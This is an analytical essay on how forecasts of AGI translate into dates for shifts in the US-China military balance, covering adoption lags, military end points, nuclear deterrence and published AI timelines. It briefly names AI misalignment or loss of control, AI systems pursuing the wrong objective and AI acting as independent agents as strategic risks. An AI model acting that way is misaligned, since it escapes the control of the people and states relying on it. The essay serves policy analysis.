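# Turning forecasts of AGI into forecasts of shifts in the military balance

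## Why the date of AGI is not the date of a military shift

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches humans across most cognitive tasks. Surveys of researchers, prediction markets and extrapolations of computing trends all give dates for its arrival, and governments have begun to treat those dates as strategic warnings. The worry is mostly that whichever of the United States and China builds AGI first might gain a military advantage that the other cannot counter. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), writing for the research organisation RAND, describe how the expectation of an "overwhelming and enduring" advantage for the first state could drive an all-out race.

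Readers can mistake a forecast of "AGI by 2030" for a forecast of "military dominance by 2030". Some authors come close to predicting the latter themselves. In *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, Zweibelson (2026) expects AI to exceed human cognitive ability within a decade or less, bringing an "immediate and total disruption" of strategic thought. In *AGI and the Future of Warfare*, a ChinaTalk interview, Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who worked on emerging capabilities at the Pentagon under President Biden, names two assumptions behind this kind of inference. The first is that AGI arrives at a single moment and causes an immediate jump in what is possible. The second is that a technical breakthrough amounts to adoption by a government, which he thinks the history of military innovation contradicts.

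Mistaking the date of AGI for the date of a military shift could be dangerous. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Karl Mueller points out that a state might attack to stop a rival's AGI project because its leaders fear a disarming strike, even if no such strike is technically feasible.

The relation between the two dates is simple to write down:

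**date of the military shift = date of the AI milestone + lag**

The milestone is the AI capability from which the lag is measured. AGI is the usual choice, though a narrower capability may serve better. The end point is the military change being forecast, and the lag is the time between them. Suppose two analysts both expect AGI in 2032. If one allows three years for the lag and the other eighteen, they will date the military change to 2035 and 2050, and better AGI forecasting will not resolve that disagreement.

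An analyst who moves the forecast date of AGI five years earlier cannot simply move the military shift five years earlier too, because the lag between them may grow. If AGI comes early, there will probably be fewer chips to run it on and fewer automated factories, and armed forces will probably have had less practice in using AI.

### The terms

The forecast date of AGI depends on how it is defined. RAND Europe (2025) defines AGI as systems that match or exceed humans "at most economically useful cognitive work". Kreps and colleagues let each contributor to their edited volume choose a definition and found that most shared the same elements: valuable tasks, performance at or beyond the human level, a general rather than narrow scope, and some autonomy. All of these definitions describe what a system can do when given a task, so a system could meet every one of them before any armed force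 had bought it, tested it or connected it to a weapon.

The *military balance* is a comparison of what rival forces could do to each other. It shifts when either side changes, but may not shift at all if both make the same gain at once. Planes and missiles can be counted, but AI cannot, as *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) observes. Assessments of AI capability are imprecise and often wrong, so different parties will probably disagree about who is ahead. A shift could therefore happen some time before the parties agree that it has.

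A *decisive military advantage* is a military lead large enough for one state to defeat or coerce a rival great power with losses it would accept. Writers on AI often use a stronger term, "decisive strategic advantage", which *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) defines as the ability to secure preferred outcomes across all levers of power and to sustain that position indefinitely. A state could have the first without the second. For example, it might win a regional war but lose its lead ten years later.

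*Adoption* covers the changes in purchasing, training, doctrine (the agreed ways of fighting) and organisation that let armed forces use a technology. *Production* means making the equipment in useful numbers. Either can cause delays even when the other goes well. A navy may own drones that no crew has trained on, or have trained crews but no factory that can supply the drones.

*Takeoff* is the continued rise in AI capability after the AGI milestone. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to measure its speed. The philosopher Nick Bostrom measures the time from human-level AI to superintelligent AI, meaning AI well beyond human ability in nearly every domain. He calls minutes to days "fast" and decades to centuries "slow". The AI researcher Paul Christiano uses economic growth, and calls takeoff slow if world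 output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one. Takeoff in Bostrom's sense could finish inside a laboratory before anything has changed in barracks or shipyards.

### Compression against absorption

Some expect only a short lag between AGI and a military shift because they think AI will compress decades of weapons progress into years. A shortage of skilled people slows the discoveries and designs that new weapons require, and AGI would make skilled thought abundant. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, gives an example. Suppose that by 2030 AI makes undersea sensing technology advance ten times as fast. By 2040 the field would have made a century of progress at the old pace, reaching roughly the level otherwise expected in 2130. The United States plans twelve Columbia-class submarines to carry nuclear missiles, and their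 value as a deterrent depends on staying hidden. Before the last of them first deployed, submarine detection would be fifty years past the level once expected at the end of that boat's life.

Sean Lavelle, a US Navy engineering officer writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, thinks AGI could shorten military innovation from decades to weeks. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, Leopold Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to leave older militaries outclassed "within a matter of years".

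The OpenAI authors present the tenfold figure in the submarine example as a supposition. They found very few measurements of AI's effect on science and no sound way to project that effect. The opinions they collected range widely. Microsoft's chief executive aims to fit 250 years of chemistry and materials science into 25, while the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan warn that AI could slow science down by getting better predictions out of wrong theories.

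The other school holds that inventing a technology matters less than absorbing it. Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, told Pruet and colleagues that AI's military impact depends mainly on "the assimilation process", and compared an unprepared military to someone with a wired jaw at a feast. In Horowitz's adoption-capacity theory, the spread of a military innovation depends on the money and reorganisation it requires. He worries that American companies will make the breakthroughs while China arrives later but adopts faster. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) cites Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe for a similar view. Based on earlier general-purpose technologies, Ding and Dafoe think it rather unlikely that a state could quickly turn AI advances into dominance, since military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of the most important weapons.

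*International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* (Weisiger, 2025) argues that any technology giving one side a marked advantage becomes an obvious target for the other, as drones in Ukraine have been met with both jamming and simple netting. Equipment in such a war needs constant replacement, so the rate of resupply limits what even a very intelligent system can achieve.

Past technology adoption is a reasonable starting point for estimating the lag between AGI and a military shift, though the actual lag could be much shorter or longer. Sarma and colleagues report that productivity gains across whole sectors of American manufacturing trailed the first adoption of electricity by two to four decades. They also report the standard reply, that software spreads almost instantly over existing networks and that ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. Neither case is a good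 proxy for an armed force. Signing up for a chatbot doesn't require a factory or new doctrine. The factory owners who rewired their plants, however, had no AI to plan the work and no hostile power to hurry them.

The two schools disagree less about whether AI will speed up research than about what happens in the steps that follow. Lavelle partly agrees with both. His cycle runs from battlefield observation through ideas, basic science, engineering design and testing to manufacture and deployment, and he expects AGI to complete the ideas and design work quickly. Laboratories, test ranges and production lines would then be the scarce resources. If he is right, the useful disagreement is over how far AI can shorten each of those steps, which can be estimated separately.

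### Turning capability into power

In *Superpowers and AGI* (August 2026), Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, assumes that AGI exists or is imminent, rather than estimating when it will arrive, and examines what the United States and China could do with it. His central claim is that building AGI would not automatically give a state geopolitical dominance. The state would have to apply AGI to specific valuable tasks, and AGI would have to do them cost-effectively compared with the alternatives. Stokes adds that converting AGI into dominance could sometimes prove unworkable.

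If AGI can arrive without shifting the military balance, a forecast of when the shift will happen has to assign some probability to "never" instead of spreading all of it over calendar years.

Stokes proposes five mechanisms through which AGI could change the balance between the two countries:

- faster economic growth and greater productive capacity
- consolidated influence over the global information environment
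- new military capabilities
- large-scale misalignment (AI pursuing aims its makers did not intend) or loss of control
- downstream political effects

Only the third is military in the ordinary sense, but the others also affect the date. Growth pays for weapons, but a richer state must still spend the money and build them. Loss of control could leave the first state to build AGI weaker than before. A planner who looks only at new weapons may miss a slow gain in strength from economic growth, or may count a development as a gain when it turns out to be a disaster.

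Stokes also divides the coming period into four phases: both states are pursuing AGI, one is on the cusp of it, one has it and the other does not, and both have it. Anyone who expects a decisive advantage from being first is relying on the third phase, so the lag between reaching AGI and fielding new forces has to be shorter than the AI lead, which is how long one state has AGI before its rival does. If the leader needs six years to turn AGI into fielded forces and the rival is two years behind, the rival will have had AGI for four years by the time the leader's new forces are ready. Stokes warns that the phases might blur together if AGI's emergence is neither discrete nor observable, in which case neither government could be sure which phase it was in. He describes his analysis as informed speculation, which is fair for a situation with no precedent. The analysis helps sort out what could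 happen but gives no durations.

### Long lags, short lags and negative ones

AGI could arrive years before it shifts the military balance. Sarma and colleagues separate three events that forecasters often treat as one: a capability first exists, probably inside the company that developed it; organisations build it into widely used products and workflows; and its effects on productivity, national security or geopolitics become measurable. A researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may therefore both be right. Horowitz describes a similar delay for collaborative combat aircraft, which are uncrewed jets that accompany crewed fighters. In his scenario, AI could fly these aircraft more autonomously and industry could build more of them at lower cost, but the United States fields none of these improvements before 2040 for bureaucratic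 and budgetary reasons. He suspects that militaries underestimate how fast AI will advance but correctly judge how slowly they themselves design and introduce equipment.

Better AI can even expose a new delay. Until recently, AI systems were too weak for many military jobs. CNAS (March 2026) argued that as they improve, trust becomes the binding constraint, because commanders have to worry that an enemy has compromised a system or that it is pursuing the wrong objective. States may also never reach some end points. James Fearon, also in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, contends that AGI would not give any state a reliable disarming strike against a well-prepared nuclear power or a perfect defence against one.

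The case for a short lag is strongest where no new hardware has to be manufactured. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a study of ways to verify agreements on AI chips, says it is hard to predict whether better AI could significantly affect military capability without new physical systems. If it could, most of the time needed for production would no longer add to the lag. Cyber operations are the usual candidate for such an effect. Even Weisiger, who doubts most claims of decisive advantage, considers them the most plausible area for AGI to outperform humans by a wide margin, although he adds that AGI has no reliable way into systems that their owners keep physically disconnected from networks. Military planning is another candidate. Pruet and colleagues describe "traps", moves that look attractive until someone thinks far enough ahead, and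 suggest that a side whose AI plans just past that depth could suddenly set traps its opponent cannot see. A software update might be enough to give a side this ability, provided that its commanders acted on the AI's advice.

The lag can also be negative, if weaker AI shifts the balance before AGI exists. Something like this is already visible in Ukraine. Shashank Joshi, defence editor of *The Economist*, told ChinaTalk that an average pilot of a small strike drone hits the target perhaps 15 to 20 per cent of the time, and a highly trained pilot in an elite unit up to 70 or 75 per cent. When AI guides the drone over the last few hundred metres, where jamming would cut the pilot's signal, he put the rate above 80 per cent after about half an hour of training. Joshi gathered these figures from operators and manufacturers, so they may overstate the improvement. But even half the claimed improvement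 would change how many drones and trained people an army needs, and the software involved is nowhere near AGI. Weisiger also expects many of the benefits of AI's speed to arrive well before AGI.

A decisive advantage need not come early too. Horowitz expects the same guidance to spread to other weapons, including the long-range Shahed drones that Russia fires at Ukraine, and if both sides use a technique, its benefits may cancel out. So AI could visibly change how wars go before AGI arrives, while the ability of one great power to defeat another with acceptable losses could come ten years or more after AGI.

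For that reason an estimate has to begin by specifying the military change, the rival and the cost. The analyst then chooses an AI milestone and checks what its published forecasts measure. The next step is to list the stages between the milestone and the military change and work out which must wait for others. Armed forces' past record of adoption gives first estimates of how long these stages take. Those estimates need adjusting for how fast AI improves after the milestone, whether there is enough computing power to put it to work, and how much it could shorten research, testing and adoption. Weapons production needs its own estimate because it depends on factories and materials. The analyst must then account for the rival, who may catch up, find countermeasures or attack first. Only after that can the analyst combine the estimates into a range of dates and compare published claims about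 AGI and military advantage with it.

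## Defining the military change to be dated

Two forecasters who both predict "military dominance by 2035" may be predicting different events. One might mean an AI system that reliably breaks into a rival's military networks, and the other the ability to disarm that rival's nuclear forces without suffering retaliation. Either would shift the military balance, but the break-ins might need only software and could begin before AGI exists, while the ability to disarm a great power could take decades to build or prove impossible.

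Most claims about AGI and military advantage refer to one of four end points, which the table lists from least to most demanding.

| End point | What the state must field | What would show that it had arrived |
|---|---|---|
| An edge in one domain, such as cyber operations | AI that finds and exploits weaknesses faster than the rival can repair them, with operators who have the authority to use it | Repeated success against the rival's best-defended networks while the state's own networks hold |
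| Superiority in one theatre, such as the seas around Taiwan | Enough weapons, munitions, bases and trained units in the region to win there | Realistic war games and exercises that the state keeps winning, with losses it would accept, even after the rival sends reinforcements |
| General conventional superiority over a great power | Similar strength in every important theatre, plus factories that can replace losses through a long war | The ability to fight in two or more regions at once without stripping either, and a rival that plans to fall back on nuclear threats |
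| The ability to neutralise a rival's nuclear deterrent | The means to prevent nearly all retaliation at once, and leaders who trust those means | No direct test short of war; indirect signs include a rival that yields over a vital interest or rushes to hide and multiply its weapons |

An edge in cyber operations will probably come first because it needs little manufacturing. Jim Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, asked a US Senate subcommittee what the government would do if an AI company could produce the equivalent of a million elite programmers "at the touch of a button". But a cyber edge could also vanish quickly, since a rival can use AI to repair its own networks. Govind Pimpale, in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, separates capabilities that a state can reveal and still use, such as nuclear weapons, from those that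 work only while they stay secret. Most cyber capabilities are of the second kind, so public evidence of an edge would probably appear well after the edge itself, and outsiders may date it too late.

Superiority in one theatre takes longer because it requires a lot of hardware, though only enough for one region. It could matter a great deal even if nuclear deterrence holds. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, point out that nuclear powers generally don't threaten nuclear war over proxy conflicts, so the side with stronger conventional forces can expect to win them. They think that if the United States lost the AGI race, it could still deter an invasion of its own territory, but probably couldn't credibly threaten nuclear war over Chinese expansion in the South China Sea.

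General conventional superiority should come later than superiority in one theatre, because the leader has to be strong wherever the rival might fight and keep replacing losses. Even then, it may not be decisive. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, does not count the United States as having a decisive advantage if it could win a war against all the BRICS countries (a bloc that includes China and Russia) but would suffer sizable losses.

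The table ranks the four by difficulty, but the hardest, neutralising a nuclear deterrent, need not come last. It requires different equipment from a conventional war, and a state could conceivably manage it without being able to win a long ground campaign.

### What "decisive" means

Nick Bostrom introduced the term "decisive strategic advantage" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Katja Grace's reading guide to the book, *Superintelligence 7* (2014), gives his definition as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. Bostrom asked whether one AI project could get far enough ahead to form a "singleton", a single decision-making agency strong enough to solve all major global coordination problems. His standard is more demanding than any end point in the table, because a state might disarm one rival and still be unable to govern the rest of the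 world.

Bostrom focuses on the gap between the leading project and the next. Past technology projects have typically led their closest followers by a few months to a few years, and a fast takeoff would make such a lead matter more. Paul Christiano, who contributed a dissent to Grace's guide, replied that new technologies usually spread before a small group can exploit them. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. This is a good argument against a company taking over the world by itself, but a weaker one against a great power doing so, because a great power starts with a much larger share of the world's output and already has an army.

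Pimpale makes Bostrom's idea easier to test by asking whether an actor has both the ability and the plausible political will to stop everyone else from developing stronger technology while continuing to develop its own. He includes will because a weapon that a government would never use gives it little advantage. In the late 1940s and early 1950s, when only the United States had practical atomic weapons and the means to deliver them, several senior American officers favoured a preventive war on the Soviet Union. President Eisenhower refused, saying "There just aren't enough bulldozers to scrape the bodies off the streets." By Pimpale's test the American monopoly was probably not decisive, although it might have been by a test of capability alone. Forecasters would do better to estimate capability and will separately, since an election can change a government's will quickly.

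Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, use the narrower term "decisive military advantage", meaning one that the first state to build superintelligence would hold over states without it. They set two conditions:

- Superintelligence must cause an extremely rapid or discontinuous leap in military capability.
- It must undermine existing deterrents, especially the ability of a nuclear power to threaten retaliation.

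They argue that anyone who wants to race for superintelligence has to assume both conditions will hold, not that either will. The leap must be rapid because slow gains would give rivals time to build their own systems and keep up. Rivals who saw the leader slowly gaining a decisive advantage could also attack or coerce it before it succeeded.

If Katzke and Futerman are right, a decisive advantage will probably come soon after superintelligence or not at all. A forecaster who expects one twenty years later has to explain why the rival failed to copy the technology or interfere with it in that time. Katzke and Futerman chose superintelligence as the milestone because it makes the strongest case. They suggest that with AGI, a state might gain more by spreading the technology through its economy than by developing it first.

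### Sudden weapons and gradual shifts

Mitre's testimony describes five problems that AGI could create for national security, two of which involve changes in the military balance. A "wonder weapon" would appear suddenly and give its owner a large first-mover advantage. His example is a cyber strike so effective that the victim could not strike back by the same means. A "systemic shift" would come as the United States, its allies and its rivals all adopted AGI at scale. It would change the terms on which militaries compete: whether it is easier to hide or to find, whether a few precise weapons beat many cheap ones, and whether commanders should centralise control. The other three problems are non-experts gaining the ability to make dangerous weapons, AI systems acting as independent agents, and instability caused by the race for AGI.

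A forecaster can date a wonder weapon by the year it first works, but a systemic shift is gradual, so the forecaster has to choose a point along the way. If finding becomes easier than hiding over fifteen years, for example, that point could be the year in which surface ships can no longer operate within range of an enemy coast. The state that benefits may also be the one that adopts AGI best rather than the one that built it first.

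Forecasts of wonder weapons tend to give earlier dates than forecasts of systemic shifts, so some of the disagreement about lags comes from disagreement about which kind of change to expect.

### The dispute over nuclear deterrence

A nuclear power deters attack mainly through its "second strike", the ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate with devastating force. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told 80,000 Hours in November 2025 that as long as this ability survives, even a large lead in AI will not let one nuclear power dominate another. They argue that contests between nuclear powers depend less on which side is stronger than on which side will run more risk. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's and American conventional forces are far superior, yet the United States has limited leverage over anything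 Russia considers vital.

A disarming strike would have to work almost perfectly. A single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, and nobody can rehearse the attack against the real target. Small chances of failure also add up. An attacker with an independent 95 per cent chance of eliminating each of ten submarines would have only about a 60 per cent chance of eliminating all ten. To raise that to 95 per cent, the attacker would need a 99.5 per cent chance against each one. In her summary of their view, Luisa Rodriguez, who conducted the interview, says that even a 95 per cent effective first strike would leave the stakes unchanged.

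Some strategists set a lower threshold. Winter-Levy describes a long-running debate in which most academics hold that destroying 90 per cent of an arsenal achieves little, because the remaining 10 per cent would still devastate the attacker. The "damage limitation" school, which has long shaped US policy, sees a huge difference between losing two cities and losing twenty, and believes that even a partial ability to disarm a rival makes threats against it more credible. Winter-Levy regards the level of acceptable damage as a political question. Analysts from the two schools could study the same forces in the same year and disagree about whether the end point had arrived, so a forecast of this kind needs to specify how many retaliatory warheads the attacker would accept.

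Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, makes the opposing case. He believes second-strike capabilities have survived because disarming a nuclear power is prohibitively expensive, and that AI could lower the cost. He measures this with the cost-exchange ratio, which is how much one side must spend to cancel out each weapon the other side adds, relative to that weapon's cost. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the defender has to spend ten times as much as the attacker. Missile defence becomes viable if AI cuts the interceptor's cost to $100,000 while the rival, without comparable AI, still pays $1 million per missile. Pimpale thinks AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware by a factor of ten by the mid-2030s.

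Pimpale's numbers do not quite support his conclusion. Cutting the price of an interceptor from $10 million to $100,000 would take a hundredfold reduction. The tenfold cut he forecasts would bring it down to $1 million, the same price as the missile. Even a tenfold cut looks difficult on his own evidence. At the two rocket companies whose accounts he examines, research and development takes 28 to 48 per cent of spending, and administration and sales take another 21 or 22 per cent. If AI eliminated all of that, costs would fall by a factor of two or three. The rest of the saving would have to come from production, which includes materials and physical work as well as desk work. Pimpale expects larger savings in defence, where paperwork and security clearances inflate prices, and he does not count better robots, which could cut costs further. Interceptors might therefore still become cheaper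 than missiles, but probably later than he suggests.

The threatened state could respond by building more weapons, sabotaging the leader's AI projects or seeking a treaty, although Pimpale doubts that a leader would sign away its advantage. New weapons may come too slowly. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) notes that the United States began building its first Columbia-class submarine in 2020 and expects to finish it in 2031. An attacker whose technology advanced several times faster than before could overtake a defence that took eleven years to build. Winter-Levy replies that many protective measures, such as using decoys or moving launchers more often, are cheap and need no advanced AI. Goldstein and Salib add that a desperate government could set weapons to launch automatically or let junior commanders launch them. Either step would help preserve deterrence but increase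 the risk of accidental war.

Both sides can agree that the outcome depends on relative speed. Winter-Levy compares how fast AI progress turns into a military advantage with how fast threatened states adapt. States have adapted slowly before. For parts of the period from the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was unusually good at tracking Soviet submarines, though never good enough for a disarming strike. In future, if AI suddenly let a state get much more out of intelligence it already collected, its rival might not know that it had to respond. By contrast, Pimpale's route to a disarming capability depends on enormous construction projects, which a rival would notice years in advance.

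Neutralising a great power's deterrent will therefore most likely become possible late or never. There is a smaller chance that it becomes possible much earlier, perhaps only briefly, mainly if AI improves very fast and the improvement stays hidden.

A rival may fear for its deterrent long before it is in danger, or notice a real danger too late. Karl Mueller's warning about attacks launched out of fear applies to the first case. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, an essay in the Texas National Security Review, describes "hype periods" in which people think a technology works better than it does, and later "trust gaps" in which they think it works worse. So if a rival scatters its launchers, that shows it is afraid, but it is only weak evidence that anyone could disarm it. An analyst worried about preventive war should forecast when a rival will become afraid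 separately from when it could be disarmed.

### Measuring a lead in years of technology

Writers on AI often measure a military lead by the number of years the weaker side would need, at the usual pace of progress, to develop what the stronger side already has. The standard example is the 1991 Gulf War, which Aschenbrenner uses in Situational Awareness to argue that a lead of 20 to 30 years can be decisive. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in. An attacker would normally want three to five times as many troops as the defender against such defences, but the American-led coalition barely matched Iraq's numbers. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours, with 292 coalition dead.

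A short AI lead can produce a gap of similar size on paper. Suppose AGI makes military research ten times as fast, and one state has AGI two years before its rival. In those two years the leader makes twenty years of progress at the old pace while the rival makes two, leaving a gap of eighteen years:

**technology gap = AI lead × (research speed-up − 1)**

If the rival then gets the same speed-up, the gap stays at eighteen years. That is slightly below the Gulf War range, which helps explain why some people expect a lead of a year or two to be decisive.

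However, the formula measures a gap in knowledge, whereas the coalition's lead in 1991 was in equipment that its members had already bought and their troops had trained to use. Eighteen years of progress in a laboratory would not win a battle until someone had built the resulting weapons, and the rival might have AGI by then. A single figure also hides differences between fields. Software for planning air raids might advance by eighteen years while warship construction advances by two.

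China is also a very different opponent from Iraq. Weisiger expects AI to widen the gap between elite militaries and unprepared ones, but thinks the gains against an advanced military without AGI would be smaller. Iraq had no nuclear weapons, so the coalition could destroy its army without risking a nuclear attack on an American city. The coalition also aimed only to drive Iraq out of Kuwait.

Mateusz cites Vietnam, Afghanistan and the later war in Iraq as evidence that a much more powerful state can still fail to impose its will. Those cases count heavily against Bostrom's end point, which requires lasting control. They are weaker evidence about superiority in one theatre, because the United States failed mainly at controlling those countries' politics, and a state that only wanted to sink an invasion fleet would not need to do that. The Gulf War is reasonable evidence that a large lead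 in fielded technology can win a regional war quickly against a weaker opponent, but poor evidence that the same lead would let one nuclear power disarm or dictate to another.

### Writing down the end point

A good specification leaves little room to argue afterwards about whether the forecast came true. It names both states and the place, and it sets a limit on losses, because "acceptable" means different things to different governments. For a nuclear end point, that limit should be a number of warheads. It should also allow for the rival's countermeasures and say how long the advantage must last, or a cyber edge that disappears within a week would count. This template covers those points:

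> By [date], [state] could [achieve a military result] against [rival] in [place], despite [countermeasures the rival could have in service], while losing no more than [limit], and could still do so [period] later, as shown by [evidence].

With illustrative values, a forecast of superiority in one theatre might read:

> By the end of 2040, the United States could break a Chinese naval blockade in the waters around Taiwan within 60 days, despite any countermeasures China had in service by then, while losing no more than ten major warships and suffering no nuclear attack. It could still do so two years later. Both claims count as shown if most members of an independent panel with access to classified war games agree with them.

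## Choosing the AI milestone and reading its forecasts

To help break a blockade of Taiwan, AI might have to design cheaper missiles, help run the factories that make them and plan the operation. The main AGI forecasts give no date for that combination of abilities, so the analyst has to pick the closest forecasted milestone and count the time needed to develop any missing abilities as part of the lag.

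A good default milestone is the least capable AI that could start the remaining stages. A more advanced milestone makes the forecast too late, because a navy could lose control of its networks years before anyone builds superintelligence. A less advanced one is fine, provided the lag includes the time AI needs to gain the missing abilities.

### Five candidate milestones

| Milestone | End points it could plausibly trigger | What it leaves out | Does anyone forecast it? |
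|---|---|---|---|
| Expert-level AI in one military field, such as cyber operations | An edge in that field; possibly a threat to nuclear forces, if the field is finding submarines | Everything outside the field, including weapons production | The main AGI forecasts do not date it, but AI companies test their models for dangerous abilities of this kind |
| Automation of AI research | None directly | Military skills and physical work | Yes, with dates as early as 2027 |
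| AGI as human-level cognitive work | A cyber edge; superiority in one theatre, if the state can build and field what the AI designs | Factory work, materials and trained units | Yes, under many definitions |
| AI that can also direct or do physical work | Superiority in one theatre; general conventional superiority | Materials, energy and trained units | Partly: some AGI definitions include robotics, and some surveys ask about automating all jobs |
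| Superintelligence | Any of the four, including neutralising a nuclear deterrent | Time to build equipment, and the rival's countermeasures | Mostly as an interval after an earlier milestone |

The automation of AI research is worth watching because it could bring every other milestone forward, even though a system that only improves other AI systems has no direct military use. Forecasters need to estimate separately how fast AI would improve once AI research is automated.

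The choice between cognitive AGI and AI that also does physical work matters most for end points that need a lot of equipment. Cognitive AGI could design a drone factory, but people would still have to build and staff it. A lag measured from cognitive AGI may therefore have to include the time needed to develop capable robots, while a lag measured from AI that also does physical work must exclude that time, or the forecast will count the same years twice.

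Some published definitions don't fit neatly into either category. Metaculus, a forecasting website, includes robotics in its definition of AGI. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* points out that robotics lags behind other abilities, so this definition could be harder to meet than one based on doing remote jobs or helping with scientific research. But the definition leaves out long projects and new scientific insights, so a system might meet it and still be unable to do most remote jobs. A Metaculus date could therefore be too late as a forecast of a cyber advantage and too early as a forecast of a revolution in weapons research.

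### Uneven abilities

A single AGI date is less useful because AI is not reaching human level at every task at about the same time. In November 2026 AI systems helped produce a machine-verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for 167 years, though people still set the research agenda and supplied the initial strategies, according to VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026). In the same month METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published results for a more ordinary task, designing new tests of AI. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

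Pruet and colleagues think this is because deep learning will solve any problem for which people can measure success, given enough computing power and data, and progress so far has been faster in subjects with clear right and wrong answers. By that reasoning, cyber operations should advance early, because it is clear whether a program has got into a network, and AI can practise on copies of real software. AI has no similar way to practise judging whether Beijing would back down after losing ten ships. Submarine detection is somewhere in between, because success is clear but every trial needs ships, sensors and a real submarine.

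An overall score can hide an important weakness. Sarma and colleagues describe a battery of tests, adapted from tests of human intelligence, on which GPT-4 reached 27 per cent of the AGI standard and GPT-5 57 per cent. Both models performed very unevenly across the tests, with serious deficits in areas such as long-term memory. Newer models are stronger, but their overall scores can still mislead. An AI system with poor long-term memory might write a good attack plan but lose track of a campaign that lasted for months.

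An AGI date is too late for some end points and too early for others. AI already helps guide drones in Ukraine, without AGI. But an AI that matches a typical person at most mental tasks may be little help with designing a torpedo, because a typical person can't design one either.

### Current forecasts and their definitions

Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, gives an early date for a fairly undemanding definition. His "minimal AGI" is an artificial agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* reports that he expected "full AGI" three to six years later. Full AGI would cover the entire range of human cognition, including inventing new scientific theories. Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* reports that in November 2026 he gave minimal AGI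 a provisional 65 per cent chance of arriving before 2028.

Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, uses a definition closer to full AGI: a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind. He has proposed training a system only on what people knew in 1911 and checking whether it could derive general relativity, as Kanchwala reports in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*. Hassabis has also brought his forecast forward quickly, according to *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), from the Chinese news site 澎湃新闻. In April 2026 he thought AGI very likely within five years, two months later he said three to five, and by October he said two to three. The October range runs from late 2028 to late 2029.

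The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, forecasts several milestones separately. Its "Automated Coder" arrives when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. A "Superhuman AI Researcher" arrives when a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than have the best human team in the world without AI. "Top-Expert-Dominating AI" is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect the Superhuman AI Researcher to arrive in 2027, and give Top-Expert-Dominating AI a 35 to 65 per cent chance of arriving before 2028. These forecasts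 assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much.

Lifland and colleagues moved their dates forward mainly because of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that progress at Anthropic, a leading AI company, was about twice as fast as before. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Lifland and colleagues infer that AI itself has made progress about 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at under 4 per cent. The model's underestimate is a good reason to expect AI sooner, but also to be wary of relying too closely on its new dates. Outsiders also can't check much of the evidence, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR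 found most informative. METR warns that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a survey from April and May, gives much later dates. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost at most five times as much to run as equivalent human labour. The institute asked its panellists whether and when most of them would agree that such a system existed. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that this would happen before 2100 and, if it did, a median date of 2050. Superforecasters, who have strong records of predicting world events, also gave 80 per cent, with a median date of 2047.

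Parts of that definition matter little to a government. An intelligence agency might pay fifty times a hacker's wage for AI that could break into a rival's command network, and it might have access to a model that no company sells. It also wouldn't need a majority of forecasters to call the system AGI before using it. Some military end points could therefore occur well before the panel's milestone.

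The gap between 2027 and 2050 comes partly from the different definitions, but the two groups also disagree about how fast AI will improve. An AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks would need at least as much skill as the panel's AGI. Yet Lifland and colleagues give it roughly even odds of arriving before 2028, while the panel's answers imply only about a 20 per cent chance of AGI by 2039.

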